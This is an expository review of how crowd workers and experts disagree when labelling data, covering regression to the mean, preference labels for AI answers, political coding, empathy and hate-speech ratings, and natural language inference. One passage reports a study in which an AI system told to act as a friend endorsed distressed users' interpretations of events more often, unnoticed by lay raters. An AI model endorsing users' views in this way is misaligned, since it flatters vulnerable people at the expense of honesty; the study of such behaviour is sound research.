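Researchers often choose contested items from a few crowd votes, and some of those votes split only by chance. Because of regression to the mean, these chance splits tend to disappear when new raters label the items, whether or not they are experts.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) uses two piles of coins to illustrate the underlying problem. The coins in one pile always land heads, and those in the other are fair. If someone flips every coin ten times, a few fair coins will land heads every time, and only more flips can distinguish them from the rigged ones.

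The same thing happened with ImageNet-v2, a replacement for a standard set of test photographs. Its builders matched the new set to the old one by the share of crowd workers who accepted each photograph's label, using around ten votes per photograph. In their figures, this share was slightly higher for the new set (73%) than for the old one (71%). Engstrom and colleagues then collected 40 votes per photograph and found that the share was lower for the new set (80.7%) than for the old one (85.2%).

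For contested items, the error makes experts look better than they are. In an invented batch of 1,000 AI answers, 900 are easy, with 90% of lay raters favouring the same label, and 100 are divisive, with lay raters evenly divided. If four lay raters judge every answer, they will split two against two on about 44 of the easy answers and 38 of the divisive ones. More than half of the items that appear contested are therefore easy.

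Three new raters from the same crowd would be unanimous on 51% of the selected items, compared with 25% if every item really were contested. If the study used three pharmacists who knew no more about the subject than the crowd, it would still report that experts had settled about half of the disagreements.

To correct for this, researchers can also give the selected items to a second sample of the crowd, and credit experts only with the agreement they reach beyond that sample's. Collecting more votes when selecting the items also helps. In Engstrom and colleagues' simplified model, with a moderately wide spread of true vote shares, 29% of a set chosen on ten votes per photograph is still effectively a sample of the unfiltered pool, compared with 9% for a set chosen on forty votes.

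### Expertise or better information

Experts may also get things that the crowd does not, such as longer instructions, a patient's record or more time. If they then agree more than the crowd does, these differences may be the reason.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, show how far agreement can rise when only the instructions change. The three, all doctoral students with training in political science, classified 100 political texts using a written codebook. Then they clarified its definitions, added rules for mixed cases and classified the texts again. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. They had seen the texts before and had written the new rules themselves, which probably helped. But most of the recent language models in the study, which had neither advantage, also agreed with the students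 more under the new rules.

If a researcher had given the old codebook to a crowd and the new one to specialists, this whole improvement would have been mistaken for an effect of expertise. To separate the effect of the instructions from that of expertise, a researcher can give each version to half of each pool. The same design can test the effect of context. If lay raters with a page from a drug-interaction reference label Item A as reliably as pharmacists do, the developer should buy the reference.

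Nakamura and colleagues did give their crowd workers the same codebooks as the students, and nobody discussed the cases. The crowd workers still agreed with the students less than the students agreed with one another. This is better evidence that the two groups really differ, but the difference may not be in knowledge, since the researchers had expected crowd workers to pay less attention.

### When expert agreement is evidence of truth

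Even a well-run study with ten experts per item measures only what experts think. For this reason, *Expert Evaluation of the Perceived Accuracy, Relevance, and Safety*, in which clinicians rated AI-written health information for older patients, uses the term "perceived accuracy." It warns that experts can rate fluent text highly even when it contains subtle mistakes.

There is good evidence, though, that agreement and accuracy often go together. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019), in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, start from a yes-or-no question on which two people make independent errors. If one is right with probability *p*ᵢ and the other with probability *p*, they give the same answer with probability

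*p*ᵢ*p* + (1 − *p*ᵢ)(1 − *p*)

Suppose the second person is right 80% of the time. Someone who is right 90% of the time will agree with them on 74% of cases, and someone who is right 60% of the time will agree with them on 56%. The more accurate person agrees with them more often, as long as the second person is right more than half the time.

The researchers then checked this against known outcomes, such as whether follow-up had shown that a patient had cancer, so the test did not depend on anyone's opinion. The rank correlation between a person's accuracy and their average agreement with colleagues was 0.56 for 101 radiologists reading mammograms and 0.83 for 40 dermatologists judging skin lesions. People who did well tended to give the same answers, while those who did badly made different mistakes.

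But these correlations describe people's averages over many cases. On the cases that most of the group got wrong, greater similarity did not mean greater accuracy. Confidence can't identify these cases either. *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (Koriat, 2012) found that people are more confident in answers that more people share, whether or not those answers are correct.

In medicine, cases like this have lasted for decades. Miller's *When is consensus knowledge based?* describes the consensus, from the mid-1950s until the 1980s, that excess acid causes peptic ulcers. An influential 1954 paper seemed to refute the rival theory that bacteria were responsible, and according to accepted physiology, bacteria could not survive in the stomach. Drug companies also had little reason to support a theory that would replace long-term antacids with one course of antibiotics. The bacterial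 theory was right, and its main proponents later won a Nobel Prize. If someone had run a labelling study in 1975, specialists would have agreed that an answer blaming bacteria was wrong, and the item would have looked expert-resolvable.

Adding more experts with the same training doesn't remove this risk. Suppose that on 5% of questions the standard textbook is wrong and every expert repeats its mistake, while on the rest each expert is independently right 90% of the time. Three unanimous experts are then right 93% of the time, but ten are right only 87% of the time. Independent slips make ten experts less likely than three to be unanimous on the questions the textbook gets right, so a larger share of their unanimous answers are textbook mistakes. If each expert instead avoided the textbook's mistakes 10% of the time, independently of the others, the figure would stay near 95% however many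 experts the researcher added.

Dellsén's *Consensus versus Unanimity* makes a similar argument about experts who copy the majority. In its example, a layperson knows that most of 100 experts accept a theory and allows a 1% chance that nearly all the others just followed the majority. The theory is then best supported when 95 experts accept it, and unanimous acceptance supports it only about as well as acceptance by 86. Independent labelling prevents experts from copying each other within a study, but it can't remove the influence of what they all learned beforehand.

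Statisticians face the same difficulty when they estimate the accuracy of medical tests without a definitive test for comparison. Their simplest models infer accuracy from how often several tests give matching results, assuming that the tests err independently. Yet tests that measure the same biomarker tend to err together, as *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* points out, and positively correlated errors make the models overestimate accuracy. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods*, however, looked for correlated errors among several laboratory methods for reading a gene and found no convincing sign of them.

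Miller thinks a consensus probably reflects knowledge if the people who agree share standards of evidence and are socially diverse, and if several different kinds of evidence appear to support their view. Social diversity matters even when the evidence looks varied. For example, if the tobacco industry had funded every study that found passive smoking harmless, the funding would explain the agreement better than the facts would.

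For Item A, consulting more pharmacists is not enough to meet these conditions. If they all look up the interaction in the same database, they may all repeat any error in it. Agreement among a pharmacist who relies on the database, a hospital doctor who has treated patients taking both medicines, and a researcher who has read the trials would be stronger evidence that the answer is unsafe.

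## What studies find when crowds and experts judge the same items

Early comparisons suggested that crowds could match experts for less money. In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) bought ten labels per item on Amazon Mechanical Turk for five language tasks that experts had already labelled. In one task, raters scored newspaper headlines for anger, fear, joy and other emotions. On average, it took four workers' combined scores to match the experts as well as one more expert did. In another task, workers chose which sense of "president" a passage used, and their majority vote differed from the experts' answer key on one of 177 passages. In that passage, the key labelled the Egyptian president as the head of a company, and nine of the ten workers rejected that label.

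On items like these, the crowd and the experts choose the same label. But Snow and his co-authors had picked tasks they expected non-experts to find natural, so the experts knew little that the workers didn't. A single worker also did worse than a single expert, so the workers' answers had to be averaged to match the experts. Across the six emotions, the average correlation with the experts' scores was 0.42 for a single worker and 0.58 for a single expert.

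*Crowdsourcing Ground Truth for Medical Relation Extraction* (Dumitrache, Aroyo and Welty, 2016) compared crowd workers with medical students on 975 sentences from medical abstracts, each with two marked terms. Fifteen crowd workers and one student judged whether each sentence said that one term treats or causes the other. The students were in their third year and had just taken the US licensing exam. The researchers scored both groups with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a rater reports relations that aren't there or misses ones that are. The crowd scored 0.91 on causes and 0.97 on treatments, while the students scored 0.84 and 0.91. Only the difference on treatments was statistically significant.

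Medical knowledge sometimes misled the students. One sentence mentioned only that someone was the first to describe the relation between haemophilia and a joint disease, but a student who knew that haemophilia causes the disease marked the sentence as stating this. Crowd workers made a different mistake, attaching a relation in the sentence to the wrong terms. For example, some of them marked antivirals as treating antibiotics in "Influenza treatments such as antivirals and antibiotics are sometimes recommended."

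The comparison favoured the crowd in several ways. Fifteen workers can outvote a careless colleague, but nobody checked the students' answers. The students also had to accept or reject a relation proposed by software, which may have tempted them to say yes, whereas the workers chose from a list. When the students and the crowd differed, the researchers decided who was right. They dropped 47 cases they couldn't decide, which are the most likely to divide experts.

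GPQA, a 2023 test of graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry, consists of questions chosen because specialists could answer them and skilled outsiders could not. It is good evidence that experts can settle some questions that other people can't. But because the questions were selected for this gap, its size doesn't indicate how often specialists could settle the items that divide an ordinary crowd.

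### Preferences between two AI answers

MultiPref, the collection that Jha reanalysed, is closer to the everyday work of AI developers. Two crowd workers and two experts labelled each pair of AI answers. When the two crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the two experts, the groups chose opposite winners in 9.2% of comparisons. In another 14.4%, one group chose a winner and the other called a tie.

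Both pools were unanimous on only 28% of the comparisons, mainly because the experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of all comparisons. That figure rules out MultiPref's original assumption that raters within each group wouldn't vary.

The two experts agreed on 49.9% of the comparisons in MultiPref, and on 27.6% the two crowd workers agreed as well. The remaining 22.3%, on which only the experts agreed, could be expert-resolvable. Much of this agreement may be luck, since two experts choosing between two labels agree half the time even when their profession is evenly divided.

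When a pool splits one against one, the analyst needs a rule for which label counts as its majority. Depending on the rule, the share of all comparisons with opposite winners ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%. The 9.2% figure doesn't depend on this rule because it excludes every comparison on which either pool split.

The disagreement may also have little to do with expertise. Jha ran the same analysis on MT-Bench, another set of AI answers, judged by both the benchmark's authors and recruited experts. On 246 items where each group was unanimous, the two groups picked opposite winners 8.5% of the time. This rate was almost the same even though neither group was a crowd. The answers and models were different, so the match could be a coincidence, but it suggests that any two groups of people may contradict each other about this often when asked which answer they prefer.

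In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined why MultiPref's raters disagree. They read a sample of comparisons that had divided the four raters and recorded one or more causes for each. The length of the answers played a part in 38% of cases, an underspecified request in 20%, formatting in 20%, and errors in an answer in only 14%. In one example, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers run to 356 and 53 words, a difference in length that a jeweller is no better qualified to judge than anyone else.

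Differences of taste would also explain why, surprisingly, the pools in Jha's analysis agreed no more often when a strong model was up against a weak one than when the models were closely matched. With a rule for breaking ties, their majority labels differed on 51% of comparisons between the most unequal models and 48% of those between closely matched ones.

Jha then gave a sample of 2,500 comparisons to three automatic judges. All three agreed with the crowd's majority more often than with the experts', by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. The first judge matched the crowd on 53.8% of comparisons and the experts on 46.9%, so a developer who checked it against crowd labels would report a better result than one who used expert labels.

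These figures cover only the comparisons in which a judge kept the same preference when Jha swapped the order of the two answers. The judges reversed their preference in 24% to 45% of cases, a much larger effect than the lean towards the crowd. When Jha included these cases, the lean shrank to between 2 and 4 points, and for two of the judges it was no longer clearly different from zero. Jha suggests that the models may have learned their preferences from paid crowd workers during training, but could not test this without information about the training data.

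The six models in MultiPref ranked in the same order whether the labels came from the crowd pool or the expert pool. Switching pools did move each model's win rate by about two points, however, and Jha estimates that a ranking of ten models would have an 86% chance of changing. Averaging over thousands of comparisons hides most disagreements between the pools, but those disagreements still affect a developer who has to use individual labels to decide which answers to send to a specialist.

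### Political texts that divide language models

Nakamura and colleagues asked more directly whether subject specialists settle difficult items. Besides the codebook experiment described earlier, they used 13 language models to repeat classification tasks from 14 published political science studies. For each study, they picked the ten texts the models agreed on most and the ten the models agreed on least. They then had 165 crowd workers label these texts with the same codebooks.

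For two of the studies, the researchers also recruited specialists with doctorates in political science who work on the subject. Two specialists decided whether United Nations speeches present climate change as a security issue, and three others decided whether the conditions of World Bank loans concern fiscal policy. The table gives the share of pairs of people within each group that chose the same label on these two tasks.

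| Group | Texts on which the models agreed | Texts on which the models split |
|---|---|---|
| Subject specialists | 93% | 60% |
| The three researchers, doctoral students in political science | 93% | 60% |
| Language models | 99% | 57% |
| Crowd workers | 60% | 66% |

On the texts that split the models, neither the crowd nor the specialists agreed. Pairs of specialists would match 60% of the time if 72% of the profession favoured one label on every text, well short of the nine in ten that counts as agreement here. On the other texts, the specialists agreed and the crowd did not. The doctoral students, who specialised in neither subject, agreed with one another exactly as often as the specialists did, so careful reading and some general training in political science seem to have been enough to settle those texts without specialist knowledge.

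Each study has only ten texts of each kind, so one changed label can move these percentages by several points. The percentages for the climate speeches also overstate how well people applied the concept, because few of those speeches treat climate change as a security issue and raters who usually say "no" will usually match. The crowd's figures may also be unusual, since across all 14 studies crowd workers did disagree more on the texts that split the models, by 14 percentage points on a measure close to the chance that two workers would give different labels.

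Nakamura and his co-authors conclude that the texts and coding rules are ambiguous in ways that expertise does not resolve. The conclusion about the rules is less certain because the researchers had reconstructed the codebooks from the published articles with the help of a language model, and specialists who wrote their own rules might have agreed more. The researchers partly addressed this by repeating the work with detailed codebooks from other studies. On two of these tasks, labels from the original coders were also available, and those coders had no clear advantage over the students. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.45 and 0.56, compared with 0.51 and 0.55 for the students.

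### Empathy, emotional support and hate speech

Experts in communication sometimes agree where crowds don't. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth et al., 2025) examines 200 conversations in which one person described a personal problem and another offered support. Unlike the crowd, the three experts had formal training in theories of empathic communication. They answered 21 questions from four rating schemes, each applied to its own set of conversations. Median agreement, measured by a weighted Cohen's kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.58 between experts and 0.33 between the crowd and the experts' middle rating.

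Experts and crowd workers sometimes judged the same reply in opposite ways. When one supporter replied, "Yea, we all wish things were different," the experts considered this dismissive. Crowd workers gave the reply four labels. One was for being dismissive, and the others were for validating the person's emotions, encouraging them to say more or showing understanding. In 48% of the conversations that the experts found dismissive, at least one crowd worker described the response as validating or understanding, but no two experts disagreed in this way.

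The people who had received the support often saw it differently from the experts. In one of the schemes, raters estimated how far a response would make its recipient feel understood, validated or cared for, and the recipients had answered similar questions about themselves. The experts agreed fairly well with one another but poorly with the recipients. On six of the scheme's nine questions, the crowd's ratings were closer to the recipients' own (median kappa 0.33) than the experts' ratings were (0.11). Kumar and her co-authors warn that recipients and crowd workers may both give generous scores out of politeness, which would make their ratings match even if the crowd had misjudged how the recipients felt. Still, when the question is how someone will feel, that person's own report is better evidence than a consensus of observers.

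In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied whether AI responses to distressed people merely comfort them or also endorse their interpretation of events, for instance by agreeing that a friend acted out of malice. Two raters from a university's professional counselling programme labelled 60 responses, and about three lay raters judged each one. The counselling raters agreed on 30 instances of endorsement, and the lay majority identified 18 of them (60%). With so few instances, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%.

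On the 12 missed instances, experts appear to agree on one label and the crowd on the opposite one. However, the counselling raters agreed much less about endorsement (kappa 0.40) than about whether a response was comforting (0.80). The 30 instances are the ones on which they agreed, and some of that agreement is probably chance. The lay raters also worked from an adapted version of the rubric, so some of the gap may come from the instructions. Individual lay raters barely agreed with one another about endorsement (intraclass correlation 0.08).

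When the researchers told the AI to act as a friend, it endorsed the user's interpretation 13 percentage points more often than when they told it to act as a therapist. Lay raters found the two versions about equally helpful, scoring them 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4, so a developer who relied on those scores would not have noticed the difference in behaviour.

In a study of hate speech, an expert mostly agreed with the crowd. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) had six German-speaking crowd workers judge whether comments on political parties' TikTok accounts were hostile to immigrants. A subject expert then labelled 120 of the comments without seeing the crowd's votes. The expert agreed with the crowd on 78 of the 81 comments where the workers were unanimous, and with the majority on 28 of the 39 where they were split.

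This result is reasonable evidence that both pools would give the unanimous comments the same label. On the split comments, the expert's 72% match with the majority could mean that the majority was usually right and other experts would agree, or that experts are about as divided as the crowd. Only labels from several experts could distinguish these explanations.

The split votes mostly concerned where criticism of immigration policy ends and hostility to immigrants begins. For example, all six workers agreed that a comment saying a party "is against criminal Ukrainians" referred to immigrants, but they split four to two over whether it portrayed immigrants negatively. The expert made the same distinction in notes on other comments, such as "restrictive position, but no clear derogation." Knowing more about German politics may help a rater understand such a comment, but it doesn't determine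 where criticism should count as hostility.

### Why the results differ

According to James, legal text and other specialised material require experts who can apply technical concepts consistently, while combined lay labels can be reliable for general tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. If so, the size of the knowledge gap between experts and lay people should explain the results. The clarity of the question and how researchers chose the items could also explain them.

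| Study | What the label depends on | How researchers chose the items | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow and colleagues | Ordinary reading | From existing sets, on tasks that suit non-experts | Both pools agree |
| Dumitrache and colleagues | What a medical sentence states | By software, then dropping undecidable cases | Both pools mostly agree |
| GPQA | Advanced scientific knowledge | For success by specialists and failure by outsiders | Experts agree, outsiders fail |
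| Jha | Which answer the rater prefers | From requests to AI systems | Experts often split |
| Nakamura and colleagues | How a written rule applies to a text | For high or low agreement among models | Experts agree on one kind of text and split on the other |
| Kumar and colleagues | How a response comes across | From four collections of conversations | Experts agree on some questions only |
| Chi and colleagues | Whether a response endorses an interpretation | To cover high and low endorsement | Both pools have difficulty |
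| Hakimi and colleagues | Where criticism becomes hostility | From crowd-labelled comments | Agreement on clear cases, unknown on the rest |

The knowledge gap explains GPQA well, but the size of the gap depends on whether a question needs knowledge that the crowd lacks, and an item's subject is a poor guide to that. For example, Dumitrache and her co-authors used medical sentences, but a careful reader could label most of them without knowing any medicine.

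The political texts are the best test of this because every group labelled the same texts under the same codebook. The doctoral students agreed far more than the crowd on the easier texts, but the specialists did no better than the students on either the easier or the harder texts. The students' advantage over the crowd therefore didn't require specialist knowledge.

More expertise can also give people more reasons to disagree. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports that mental-health experts assessing AI safety disagreed because of their different clinical philosophies.

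None of the recent studies tests the most useful case. To measure how many contested AI answers are like Item A, a researcher would need to collect factual answers on which a large crowd had split and have at least five independent specialists judge each one. MultiPref uses similar material, but only two experts judged each comparison, and they reported which answer they preferred. The political study used real specialists, but its texts are not AI answers and its labels depend on a coding rule.

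The clarity of the questions is a better-supported explanation. In Kumar and her co-authors' study, the experts agreed well on questions about something visible in the text. Their median kappa was 0.77 when they judged whether a response gave practical advice, but 0.29 when they judged whether it communicated an understanding of the other person's feelings. Part of this explanation is circular, since the researchers decided which questions were clear after seeing where the experts agreed. The codebook experiment by Nakamura and his co-authors is stronger evidence, because the texts stayed the same while the wording changed.

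Hakimi and colleagues also rewrote an unclear question. In a trial, ten crowd workers decided in one step whether a comment was anti-immigrant, and their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.175. The researchers then asked separately whether the comment referred to immigrants and whether it portrayed them negatively. Agreement among six new workers (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.49. The improvement can't all be due to the wording, because the researchers had recruited eight new workers and removed two, one of them for disagreeing with the rest.

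However, a clear question doesn't guarantee that the crowd will agree with the experts. Across the 21 questions that Kumar and her co-authors studied, the correlation between the experts' agreement with one another and their agreement with the crowd was only 0.17. With an automatic judge in place of the crowd, the correlation was 0.67. When a question was clear enough for the experts to agree with one another, the judge tended to agree with them too, but the crowd often didn't.

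The form of the question may also explain why automatic judges agree more with the crowd in MultiPref and more with experts elsewhere. In the empathy study, the judge's median kappa was 0.60 with the experts and about 0.30 with the crowd. On endorsement, the two judges that Chi and her co-authors used reached 0.63 and 0.65 with the counselling raters' average, but only 0.40 and 0.34 with the lay raters'. These judges answered specific questions that came with definitions or worked examples, whereas Jha's judges picked the better of two answers. A detailed rubric may give a judge much of what the experts know about the task. But the studies used different models and material, and nobody has yet compared the two kinds of question with the same judges and raters. Even with a rubric, a judge can agree with experts less than the crowd does. In the hate speech study, one judge that used the same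 two questions as the human raters matched the expert on 76% of comments, against 88% for the crowd's majority, mostly because it found hostility where the expert found none.

The choice of items has the largest visible effect on the headline figures. *Why They Link* (2026), a study of why people put links in social media posts, reports a kappa of 0.79 between crowd workers and experts. But the experts, who were the paper's authors, checked only 775 posts on which the crowd had reached a high consensus. The figure fairly describes agreement on those posts, but it doesn't measure whether the experts could have settled the contested ones.

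The political texts show how much the choice of items can change a result, even when the raters and rules stay the same. If one text in ten were the kind that language models disagree on, the specialists' overall agreement would be about 90%. If half were, it would be 77%. Researchers who used only such texts would report 60% agreement and might conclude that the specialists were unreliable. If they left those texts out, they would report 93% and might not discover that the specialists ever disagreed.

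## Disagreement that survives more raters: judging whether one sentence follows from another

Natural language inference, a standard task in language research, has no obvious specialists, unlike political science or counselling. A rater reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, gave their raters the example of a woman standing on a beach with her feet in the water. This entails that she is outside, contradicts the claim that she is in her living room, and leaves open whether she has brown hair.

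Under the usual definition, one sentence follows from another if a typical reader would conclude that it is most likely true, using an ordinary understanding of language and common background knowledge. This excludes most of what a specialist could add. In one pair from the research, the first sentence states that Joseph Lister pioneered carbolic acid for wounds and James Young Simpson experimented with chloroform, and the second states that they were the only people to use these substances for those purposes. A historian of medicine knows that other doctors used chloroform, but raters are meant to judge what an ordinary reader would infer from the first sentence. Of 100 crowd workers, 65 chose neutral, 21 contradiction and 14 entailment.

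Some pairs have two defensible labels because one of the sentences has two meanings. For example, "John and Anna are married" may be followed by "John and Anna are not a couple." If the first sentence means that they are married to each other, the second contradicts it. If it means that each of them has a spouse, the second may or may not be true, so the label is neutral. When Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) showed this pair to nine crowd workers in *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, five chose neutral and four chose contradiction. A linguist could describe both meanings but would have to ask the speaker which one was intended.

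### Fifty ratings per pair

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski wanted to know whether such splits are noise, random scatter around one true answer. They took 100 pairs from each of five datasets and showed every pair to 50 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The workers moved a slider from −50 (the second sentence is definitely false) to 50 (definitely true). After removing unreliable workers and unusable ratings, the researchers had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each. They rescaled each worker's ratings to the same mean and spread, because some people use the ends of a slider more than others.

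If the disagreement is noise, the ratings should form a single bell curve around the true answer, with a wider curve for harder pairs. If the raters fall into camps, a weighted sum of several bell curves should fit better:

f(*x*) = *w*₁N(*x*; μ₁, σ₁²) + *w*₂N(*x*; μ₂, σ₂²) + …

Each N is a bell curve with centre μ and variance σ², and *w* is that cluster's weight. If half the raters leave the slider near 0 and half push it near 50, a single curve would centre on 25, where nobody answered, while a two-cluster curve would peak near 0 and near 50. A curve with more clusters can always fit the same ratings more closely, so the researchers held back ten ratings per pair, fitted both models to the rest and checked which model gave the ten a higher probability.

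One cluster was enough for most pairs. But for 20% of pairs, the fitted model had a second cluster with more than a fifth of the weight. Where the two models differed, the extra clusters usually predicted the held-back ratings better. Few pairs had more than two large clusters. In one pair with two clusters, raters disagreed over whether swatting something is necessarily forceful, and in another, over whether a person who "confesses that" something happened must be telling the truth.

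This is good evidence that a new sample of similar raters would split the same way, but it doesn't rule out that one camp is mistaken. Lay ratings of Item A could also form two clusters, and a pharmacist would still know which was right. There is no comparable authority for "swat", since a dictionary can only record how people use the word.

The raters might also have been imagining different circumstances, in which case more context should reduce the disagreement. To test this, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski took sentences from Wikipedia and replaced one word in each with a related word. Raters compared the two words alone, the two sentences, or a paragraph and the altered sentence. The average variance of the ratings rose with context, from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. For instance, raters who saw only the words agreed that boating may or may not involve picnicking.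 When a paragraph described boating on a particular canal, a larger group decided that it ruled out picnicking and a smaller group stayed near neutral.

Longer texts are more tiring to read, which could make ratings scatter more even if nobody's interpretation changed. The advantage of the several-cluster model is a better guide to differences in interpretation, because random scatter shouldn't increase it. It rose from 0.11 for words to 0.21 for sentences, but was almost the same for paragraphs, at 0.22. Extra context therefore didn't reduce the disagreement, though going from sentences to paragraphs may not have increased it much. The researchers also hadn't chosen the paragraphs to answer the question in dispute. If raters disagree about whether anyone ate lunch at a canal, a paragraph about the canal is less useful than a note saying whether anyone did.

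### A hundred labels per pair

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, went further and collected 100 labels per pair. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, includes 3,113 pairs from two older datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI. For each of these pairs, only three of the five original raters had chosen the same label. To keep out careless workers, the researchers first tested applicants on five easy pairs, and about 40% failed. About one in ten of the later pairs was a hidden check.

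The extra labels settled some pairs and left others evenly split. In one pair, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and the second sentence is "A woman is listening to music." The original raters voted 3–2 for entailment, but 93 of the new labels were neutral. In another, a person is gliding with a huge parachute at sunrise, and the second sentence says that the person is falling to safety. The original vote was again 3–2 for entailment, but the new labels split 50–50 between entailment and neutral. The majority label changed for 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MultiNLI pairs. Some of these changes are regression to the mean, which researchers should expect whenever they select items based on a few votes.

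The instructions probably mattered too. Workers were supposed to choose entailment only if the second sentence was "definitely correct," and a woman wearing headphones might not be listening to music. The median worker also spent only 10 to 13 seconds on each pair. A hundred labels give a precise estimate of how such workers divide after a quick reading, but not of how they would divide with more time to think.

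### Rewriting the sentence

Liu and colleagues tested how much of the disagreement disappears when the wording has only one meaning. Their dataset, AmbiEnt, contains 1,645 sentence pairs, about 35% of them ambiguous. Linguistics students and the researchers wrote a separate version of each ambiguous sentence for each of its meanings.

Nine crowd workers judged each ambiguous pair. They first labelled the original pair. Then they saw the unclear sentence on its own with three interpretations, usually the two rewrites and a decoy, and marked the ones it could mean. The researchers had made the decoy by machine-translating the sentence into Yoruba and back, which gave a close but often inexact paraphrase. Finally, the workers labelled the pair again with each interpretation in place of the unclear sentence.

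Agreement (Fleiss' kappa) rose from 0.12 on the original pairs to 0.67 on the rewritten ones. The table shows the votes on four of them.

| Original pair | Votes on the original | One rewrite | Another rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| "John and Anna are married." / "John and Anna are not a couple." | 5 neutral, 4 contradiction | "both married": 7 neutral, 2 entailment | "married to each other": 9 contradiction |
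| "I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car." / "The cat was not hit by a car." | 7 neutral, 2 contradiction | "I'm worried": 9 neutral | "I'm sorry to share that": 9 contradiction |
| In March, a couple plans a wedding for "next December." / The wedding is next year. | 3 entailment, 2 neutral, 4 contradiction | "December next year": 9 entailment | "the coming December": 9 contradiction |
| The novel "has been banned in many schools." / It "has not been banned in many schools." | 4 neutral, 5 contradiction | "There are many schools where the novel has not been banned": 9 neutral | "It is not the case that the novel has been banned in many schools": 9 contradiction |

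The workers marked 97% of the genuine interpretations as possible, compared with 47% of the decoys, so most of them could see both meanings once someone pointed them out. In the original task, they had to choose one, so a 5–4 vote between two labels didn't mean the two sides understood English differently.

The size of the improvement depends on how the researchers chose the pairs. They selected pairs because the wording supported different labels, and wrote each rewrite to support only one. The rise in kappa shows that rewriting ambiguous sentences increases agreement, but it doesn't measure what share of ordinary disagreement comes from ambiguity. A rewrite can also leave room for different readings. Two of the nine workers who read that John and Anna are "both married" concluded that they were not a couple, presumably because a speaker who meant a couple would have put it differently.

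*From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) proposes making this a routine part of the task by detecting ambiguity, writing a version for each meaning and classifying each version separately. Someone still has to decide which version applies. That is easy if the ambiguity is in the question put to the raters, because the requester knows what they meant to ask. If the ambiguity is in an AI answer, a rewrite produces a different answer, and users who received the original may still misread it, so the split vote on the original is useful information about how readers will interpret it.

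### Asking raters to review their own reasons

Some labels in a split vote are mistakes. For *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators label 500 pairs from ChaosNLI to find these mistakes. The annotators were master's students in computational linguistics and the paper's first author. They could give a pair more than one label, and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label.

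At least a month later, the same four people saw all 1,933 explanations, including their own, with the names removed, and judged whether each made sense for its label. The researchers counted a label as an error if none of the people who had given it still accepted their own explanation. This is close to the definition of a label error as a label that a competent rater would withdraw on inspection.

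| Which labels count | Labels per pair | Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) |
|---|---|---|
| All original labels | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Those whose own author still accepts the explanation | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Those whose explanation at least two of the other three accept | 1.28 | 0.69 |

By this definition, 129 of the 878 distinct labels (15%) were errors. Some of the original disagreement was therefore error, but some pairs still had more than one acceptable label after the stricter check by colleagues.

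The rise in alpha is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because the procedure deletes rejected labels, which tends to remove the minority view. It doesn't show that the four annotators would agree if they labelled the pairs afresh. They had also read one another's reasons by then, which may have persuaded some to change their minds.

Whether a label counts as an error can depend on whose judgement is used. In one pair, the first sentence says that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the second says that they can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose neutral because the text gives only the lowest price. One chose entailment and one chose contradiction, and both later rejected their own explanations, which makes both labels errors by the researchers' definition. Yet two of the other three annotators had accepted the explanation for contradiction, which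 was that the text says 5 or 6 cents, not $5.

### Whether linguists agree more than crowds

Linguists are the closest to experts on this task, but the evidence that they agree more than crowds is weak. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared VariErr with LiveNLI, a dataset labelled by crowd workers. The four VariErr annotators all gave the same label on 44% of pairs, while four crowd workers who had labelled many of the same LiveNLI pairs did so on 22%.

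However, the LiveNLI pairs were harder. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023), which introduced the dataset, reports that for 60 of its 122 pairs, only two of the five original raters had agreed. For every VariErr pair, three had agreed. The choice of pairs could explain much of the gap.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues think that a few trained annotators can outperform a large crowd at finding errors. Of the 100 labels with the fewest approvals from other annotators, 47 were errors, compared with 35 of the 100 labels chosen by the fewest of ChaosNLI's 100 crowd workers. But only the annotators had read the explanations. Their own later judgements also defined what counted as an error, which favours people with the same training.

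Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's data allow another comparison of experts with crowds, though an indirect one because the sentences differed. Researchers in the field had labelled one of their five sources, and crowds had labelled another, MultiNLI. The new crowd's majority matched the researchers' labels on 69% of pairs and the earlier crowd's labels on 71%. These similar rates give no evidence that the experts applied a standard that crowds don't share.

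Training seems to help more when the question has a definite answer. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested whether people could tell if "they" refers to one person or several. Local students who had training in language but weren't native English speakers were right 81% of the time, compared with 69% for native-speaking crowd workers. The crowd workers who described themselves as experts in English did no better than the rest, but the paper suggests that the recruitment platform's description of expertise hadn't made clear that it meant linguistics. The students may also have paid more attention.

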